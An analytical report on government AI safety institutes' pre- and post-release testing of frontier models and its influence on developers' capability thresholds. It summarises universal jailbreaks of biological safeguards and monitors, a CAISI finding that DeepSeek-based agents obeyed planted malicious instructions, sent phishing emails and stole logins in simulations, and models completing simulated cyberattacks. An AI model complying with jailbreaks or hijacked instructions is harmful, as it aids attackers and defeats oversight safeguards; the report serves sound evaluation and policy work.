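On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High was the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

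The improvement was modest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent about as capable as o3 on most tasks and better on those that require finding and combining many sources. On ten difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. On OpenAI's own tests, the agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. It scored highest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42%.

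Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards were more impressed. On average, they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

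OpenAI also ran a trial in which novices took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent had no large effect. The trial is weaker evidence of the model's ability than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards, so a weak result could mean that the model knew little or that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's participants used models without safeguards.

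*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, observed that the system performs similarly to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High three months earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing High without definitive evidence. The new classification seems to owe more to OpenAI's greater caution than to any jump in ability, and that caution was sensible for a model this close to the threshold.

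The institutes appear in the system card's section on safeguards. The outside evidence in its assessment of the agent's biological abilities comes from SecureBio, the consultancy Signature Science and individual experts, not from the institutes. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to prototypes to attack the model and the monitors around it, using biological queries that OpenAI supplied. The first rounds used o3 and an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The wording leaves it slightly unclear who found them, but OpenAI then praises AISI's investigations as "thorough and instructive".

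The institutes' published work therefore bears on whether the safeguards were good enough for a High model, not on whether the agent was one.

### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and treated its main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, under the same threshold. It again said that it lacked definitive evidence and that the model was on the cusp, but it gave a different main reason for the decision. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI chose High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable.

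SecureBio's results show why OpenAI could not point to a clear advance. The table gives average scores over ten runs on four sets of biology questions, using versions of the models with their normal safety training. The human experts answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
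| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

GPT-5 was no better than o3 on three of the four tests. With safeguards removed, the two models also scored almost the same on a long virology design task, at 0.825 and 0.830. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on OpenAI's new test of practical laboratory errors. Both models scored well above most human experts on SecureBio's questions, but such scores do not show whether a novice could carry out the work.

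The institutes had a wider role than in July. CAISI worked under a newly signed agreement that covered tests before and after release. OpenAI said both institutes evaluated GPT-5's biological, chemical and cyber abilities and its safeguards, but it did not publish their findings on the model's abilities. OpenAI said it treated GPT-5 as over the biological threshold to prepare for later versions, so even a finding that GPT-5 was weaker than expected would not have removed that reason.

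OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High threshold for cybersecurity, so an alarming result from an institute could have challenged that classification. Testing by Pattern Labs supported it. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs found that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Neither OpenAI nor either institute has reported any disagreement over the classification.

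AISI's work on the safeguards is better documented. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making its answers worse, though OpenAI's separate monitor flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer of the biological safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 before fixing it, because it judged that few people could find such a jailbreak unnoticed. The system card, published on release day, said that the jailbreak "is being patched" and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

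### Months of attack and repair

Both companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they expected that an amateur would take weeks or months to build a biological weapon and would need help repeatedly. A jailbreak that works on almost every question could provide that help throughout, while one that extracts a single answer is of limited use.

OpenAI trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also passed conversations about biology to a slower reasoning model, which checked whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI looked for suspicious accounts and banned them. Anthropic put classifiers around Opus 4 that screened both the user's messages and the model's answers as they appeared, and it ran slower monitoring afterwards to find attacks that had got through.

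On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of how the institutes had tested these defences. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) dates AISI's work on biological safeguards from May and describes it as continuous instead of tied to one launch. AISI received:

- prototypes of the safeguards before their release
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
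- the monitor's written reasoning, which made it easier to see why an attack had failed
- the option of having particular safeguards and account bans switched off

The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material bypass the moderation system. OpenAI does not say how long each fix took.

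According to OpenAI's account of AISI's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. An attack on the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the attacker was developing it. AISI had information and freedoms that ordinary attackers lack, so its success rate overstates the danger from the public, but these advantages also let it find faults before someone else did.

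CAISI's best-documented result from that summer concerned computer security, not biology. After the release of ChatGPT agent, CAISI found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The episode is strong evidence that CAISI can improve a product, but it doesn't show whether that product was over a threshold.

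Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similarly deep access. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers for models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, before and after deployment. They received models with different levels of protection, from none to full, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. At the busiest times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

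The institutes found several universal jailbreaks and other ways past the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguard architecture, because patching only that attack would have left related attacks open. This is the largest change that either company attributed to an institute in 2025. Anthropic does not say which institute found the attack, when it rebuilt the system or how many weaknesses the testers reported. It was still using the most recent jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences.

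Anthropic also credits the institutes with testing its assumptions and pointing out where its threat models needed more evidence. This advice could affect how the company judges a threshold, but Anthropic gives no example of a judgement that changed.

Both accounts come from companies with a reason to present voluntary cooperation as a success. They are still better evidence than the single sentences in the 2024 system cards, because they link particular kinds of finding to particular repairs. AISI gave its own public account in December. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces its first public overview of two years of testing, in areas including safeguards, biology and chemistry. The factsheet says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but it does not mention capability thresholds.

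### Why repairs are faster than new threshold calls

A developer can check for itself whether a jailbreak works by running it, without anyone having to agree on what "significantly assist" means. If it works, the developer can repair the classifier, run the jailbreak again and ask the institute to try variations.

The repair can also be quick. Anthropic estimated in May 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that fixing a weakness that required a new design would take weeks to months. It could generate variations on a known attack and train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluate it in another hour or two, but deployment could take days. In one experiment, training on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false alarms on one set of biology questions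 rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Even so, a jailbreak's importance depends on how well the model performs once someone has used it. Anthropic measured this for one jailbreak in a second trial, with three groups of eight novices. Participants who used the jailbreak on a protected model planned no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unprotected model did significantly better. Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak weakens a model this much, and AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5's refusals, for example, did not.

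Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An institute could therefore break the safeguards without showing that Anthropic had failed its own standard, as long as the company repaired them quickly.

Findings about ability are slower to produce and easier to dispute. Question sets are easy to run, but the best models had already passed the expert scores on several of them. Human trials are a more direct test, but they take days of participants' time and have wide margins of error unless they are large. Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Developers will often release a model commercially before this is known.

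A precautionary rule lets the developer act without waiting, but it also reduces the influence of an institute's capability tests on the decision. A low score rarely proves that the model is far enough below the threshold. To reverse the decision, an institute would need strong evidence of safety, which is harder to obtain than evidence of a fault.

Ability tests can also come too late for some protections. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 for dangers from autonomous behaviour and found them unlikely. In the system card, OpenAI reports METR's warning that if the result had been different, the best time to act would already have passed. Some of these dangers, such as misuse inside the company and theft of the weights, can arise before any public release. The concern about theft also applies to a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

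### The effect on each decision

The table applies the same four questions to each of the biological calls.

| Model | What the institutes found | What the developer decided | Did the finding change the threshold call? | What the institutes could not compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weaknesses in the classifiers; ability results unpublished | ASL-3 as a precaution | No sign of it; Anthropic had planned the safeguards beforehand | Publication of the ability results, or a joint test of Sonnet 4 |
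| ChatGPT agent | Seven universal attacks | High as a precaution | No sign of it; the published findings concern safeguards | Their own choice of test questions, or a part in the ability assessment |
| GPT-5 | Several jailbreaks, one through every layer; ability results unpublished | High as a precaution | No sign of it; OpenAI's main reason was readiness for updates | A delay until OpenAI had closed the last route |

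Neither company reports that an institute changed the wording of its threshold or the terms of a release. Private advice may have reinforced the decision to be cautious, especially on chemical weapons, where Anthropic relied on others for its evidence. The institutes' influence on safeguards is much clearer, because both companies describe fixing problems the institutes found.

The developers might have made some of those repairs anyway, since Anthropic paid independent researchers for universal jailbreaks and OpenAI hired several outside teams. One of these teams, FAR.AI, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found partial weaknesses, but no complete bypass that kept the quality of the answers high. AISI found a way through every layer. OpenAI had chosen to let AISI study its safeguards since May and read the monitor's reasoning, so the difference may reflect time and access as much as skill.

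## 2025 and 2026, missing tests and thresholds rewritten by developers alone

AISI and CAISI got deep access in 2025 because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their help. Google gave AISI one of its most important models only after releasing it to the public, and there is little public evidence that xAI or Meta offered early testing. CAISI also began testing Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote several of the thresholds that the institutes' tests were meant to inform.

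### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025), but published no safety report with it. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not published a model card, its name for such a report, because the release was experimental. PauseAI is a campaign group and a party to the dispute.

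Google published the model card on 16 April, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI calls essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming any. When Fortune asked in April whether AISI had taken part, Google said only that the model had been tested before release.

In a letter published by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the letter objected to the model's release without key safety information. The letter also asked Google for a firm timeline for safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed it, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated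 such commitments as optional.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But TIME confirmed that AISI had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model afterwards.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise in question. The Seoul text allowed Google to decide that its own tests were enough, but Google had also committed to explaining what role, if any, governments play in assessing risks. It could have met that commitment with one sentence saying that AISI had not tested the model before launch, but it published no such statement for five months. Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models. Fortune judged that Gemini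 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified.

Google decided that the model had reached none of the company's thresholds, although its results on cyberattack tasks had set off an early warning that a later version might. Because the decision was close, an independent test before 25 March could have been useful. AISI has published no report on the model, so outsiders cannot tell what AISI later found or whether Google changed anything in response. AISI could not compel Google to provide the model earlier or to say publicly when it had provided it.

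AISI announced a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, three months after the letter. Neither side has publicly linked the two.

### xAI and Meta

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and xAI released Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July. Neither institute has published a test of any of them. The titles and summaries on UK AISI's list of its work up to November 2026 mention models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, but none from xAI or Meta. AISI may have tested some privately, since it does not name every model it examines.

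CAISI announced a testing agreement with xAI only on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Grok 4 had come out ten months earlier. The announcement did not include Meta. If CAISI saw either company's models before release in 2025, it did so without an announced agreement.

Early access would have mattered most for Llama 4, because Meta let anyone download the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard after an institute breaks it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Meta cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards altogether. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither institute could use them to obtain a model.

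### CAISI's new mission

The US institute was changing its own priorities at the same time. Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and the announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, focused more on innovation and foreign competition than on safety. In it, he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it".

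The statement told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In 2024, CAISI had also tested models' ability to do AI development, and shortly before the change it took part in tests of Claude Opus 4's autonomy. Neither subject is on the new list, though "such as" leaves room for them. The omission matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

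CAISI also gained new subjects to assess: the abilities of "adversary AI systems", how widely people use foreign models, and whether those models contain backdoors (hidden ways to make them misbehave) or spread foreign influence. In a plan published that July, the White House told CAISI to test leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

### Tests of Chinese models

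CAISI published the first of these tests on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Five more assessments followed, one of them conducted jointly with AISI.

| Model | Developer | Result published | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
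| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Cyber ability similar to that of a US model four months older |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | Well below the leading US models at cyberattack |
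| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at cyberattack |

These are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran them on rented servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not limit CAISI's time or see its questions. In that respect, CAISI had more freedom than AISI did with o1 in 2024.

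In the DeepSeek test, CAISI found much weaker safeguards than in the US models. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and stole login details. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

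By 2026 CAISI was concentrating on measuring how far behind the Chinese models were. It borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, then converts the abilities into points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

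DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with US models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. AISI measured a narrower gap on cyber tasks alone, finding GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro similar to leading closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

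GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI warned that users who run the model themselves can remove the refusals it does have.

### How the Chinese developers responded

The assessment of Kimi K3 was the only one published before the model's weights. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests.

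The institutes used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks once given a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

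*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights a few days later. Moonshot could have read the result as a warning or as reassurance, since the institutes found weak safeguards but also placed the model well behind its US rivals. There is no public evidence that the assessment affected the release.

Z.ai came closer to acting as if it had a threshold. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to use the time for security assessments and stronger safeguards, and to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. CAISI had published its criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards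 four weeks before the announcement.

That timing is suggestive, but Z.ai gave its new model's ability as the reason and had some evidence for it. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a benchmark of exploit-building, on which CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4%. The delay also seems to have achieved little. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its researchers compared GLM-5.3 unfavourably with Anthropic's own models.

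No Chinese developer has publicly credited a CAISI assessment with changing a release, a safeguard or a threshold. Most of the assessments came too late to do so, because a threshold is supposed to govern decisions made before release. CAISI's results also do not show whether a model has reached a threshold. Placing V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier compares it only with other models, and the frontier itself may be safely below the level at which a given danger arises or well past it.

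Buyers and governments can use such results more easily. A business choosing a model for its email system can avoid one that attackers easily hijack, and a government can estimate how soon an ability it has seen in a restricted US model will be available to anyone. Those decisions may eventually put commercial pressure on a developer. But a free model can still spread quickly. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

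### Lost independence or sharper focus

Critics of the June 2025 change can point to how the government used the first DeepSeek results. When Lutnick announced them, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A body whose minister wants American companies to win is in an awkward position when it tests those companies' models, especially if it finds something that might delay a release.

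Later events strengthened this criticism. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the removal of one CAISI director after four days and the resignation of another after three months. Khanna (2026) also cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments and that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and was asking for an explanation, so his letter does not establish that the reports were right.

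One complaint in the letter is easier to check. CAISI's 2025 assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking both measured how far the models agreed with Chinese Communist Party positions. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI's published results on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such measurement. CAISI therefore stopped publishing results on this subject less than a year after it started, although the White House had specifically told it to cover the subject.

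The argument for a sharper focus is that a small body may do better work by testing a few dangers well, including cyberattack and biological weapons, for which developers have thresholds. After the change, CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI fixed within a day, and worked with Anthropic on its classifiers. It also published results that did not suit the minister's message. In May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

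On this evidence, CAISI's measurements look sound. The stronger worry is what it chooses to measure and whether it may publish. Its political superiors have more influence over those choices than any developer does. If political superiors can tell an institute to drop a subject, the institute is also a less useful check on a company that drops the same subject from its thresholds.

### New wording for old thresholds

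OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic revised its again several times in 2026. The table paraphrases the most important wording changes.

| Threshold | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biology and chemistry | Helps an expert develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one (2023) | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats (2025) |
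| OpenAI, High for cybersecurity | Builds valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out such attacks from a detailed plan (2023) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets (2025) |
| OpenAI, persuasion | Four levels, from Low to Critical (2023) | No threshold (2025) |
| Anthropic, automation of AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speeds up the scaling of AI (2024) | Doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities (2026) |

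OpenAI said in April 2025 that it wanted to reserve thresholds for severe harms that were plausible, measurable and new, and that would be sudden or irreversible. It decided to handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and models' ability to copy themselves, to a list of subjects for further research that have no thresholds. A new clause also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

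The revision did not weaken every threshold. A model can now reach the High level for cybersecurity by attacking "reasonably hardened" targets, which should be easier than attacking the hardened targets in the old definition. For biology, OpenAI kept help for experts only at the Critical level, so a model useful to experts but not to novices could now stay below High.

In its March 2025 revision, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, so that a model able to replace a junior researcher would require different safeguards from one able to greatly accelerate progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. In May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against certain insiders. The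 institutes were testing Opus 4 before its release, but nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic asked them about the change.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the world might be no safer if one careful company stopped while others carried on. That is a serious argument, but the change removed the consequence that had made crossing a threshold so important.

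Neither company has credited either institute with any of these changes. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the government when a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, so officials would learn of the decision after Anthropic had made it. AISI's list of published work includes nothing about either company's new wording. The closest item is an October 2026 post on the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need.

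There are reasons to let developers revise thresholds without an institute's approval. They wrote the first ones in 2023 with little testing to guide them, and some of the wording proved hard to apply. An institute that approved new wording would also share responsibility for it, which AISI has avoided by refusing to act as a certifier. But a developer that controls a threshold's definition can make an institute's work irrelevant to its decisions without disputing the results. In December 2025 AISI published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, eight months after OpenAI had removed its threshold for persuasion.

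## February to April 2026, cyber thresholds and institute test results

OpenAI rewrote its High threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025. It first treated a model as exceeding that threshold on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April.

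AISI had early access to all three models, and CAISI to at least the two from OpenAI. OpenAI published the institutes' findings on GPT-5.5's abilities, which it had not done for o1 or GPT-5. Outsiders could therefore compare a government test result with the wording of the threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 10 December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

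OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing it without that caveat as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI based the decision on three benchmarks. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a warning score.

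| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | Real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | 15 scenarios on simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three warning scores. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real targets. The scores therefore did not establish whether the model had reached High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

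The scores for whole attacks are also less precise than they look. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. A model that completes a scenario 4% of the time has roughly an even chance of passing it, so two equally able models can easily get different results. In March, GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High for the same precautionary reason, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

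OpenAI names both institutes in the safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, but not in its assessment of the model's abilities. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours that needed only one user message. With up to 200 tries, it worked on about 78% of the prohibited requests OpenAI supplied.

CAISI's work was more relevant to the threshold. Its experts used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and CAISI's finding is direct evidence of at least the discovery part. But OpenAI presents the finding as support for giving defenders access to the model. The only outside tester of cyberattack in the section on abilities is Irregular, a security company, which found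 that the model solved none of its long attack scenarios.

OpenAI does not report making a fix in response to AISI's jailbreak. Testers it hired had found six universal jailbreaks of the same monitoring system in 1,375 hours, and OpenAI decided that these could be fixed after the release.

The release also revealed a problem with the wording of OpenAI's framework. The 2025 version requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might act against its developer's intentions, before a company-wide rollout of any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to cover only models that can also work alone over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability. An institute that read the original text differently could not have forced OpenAI to follow its reading.

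### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic cited these findings as its reason for limiting the model to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. By early May about 40 organisations had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

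AISI also tested the model before release and published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested the model on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that lead to the equipment, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

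AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Anthropic's findings were more alarming than AISI's because they involved operating systems and browsers, which are among the most heavily defended software in common use. AISI's results may have made Anthropic more confident in its decision. The company says it gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its overall risk assessment. But it cites its own tests when explaining the restricted release.

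Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not follow from a capability threshold either. The company states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic could therefore relax the restriction later without having to show that the model was below any threshold.

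### GPT-5.5

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, as it had the model's two predecessors. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) places the model below Critical, the level that would have required OpenAI to halt development.

Both institutes received a version representative of the one OpenAI was about to release, along with a model that refused fewer requests. This was much better access than they had to o1 in 2024.

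AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall on the institute's narrower hacking tasks, though the model's lead was within the margin of error. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% ± 12.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% ± 19.8 when one success in five attempts counted as solving a task. On single attempts, they scored 66.7% ± 15.9 and 52.4% ± 19.2.

These margins are wide because there were few tasks. The five-attempt scores match GPT-5.5 solving 19 of 21 tasks and GPT-5.4 solving 15, with 95% margins, and the two ranges overlap between about 78% and 91%. Even if GPT-5.5 solved every task that GPT-5.4 did and four more, the evidence of an improvement would be modest, because if the models were equally good, the four tasks on which they differed would all favour the same model one time in eight.

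GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. The record at the time was Mythos Preview's 3 of 10. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had finished it. GPT-5.5 failed the industrial range.

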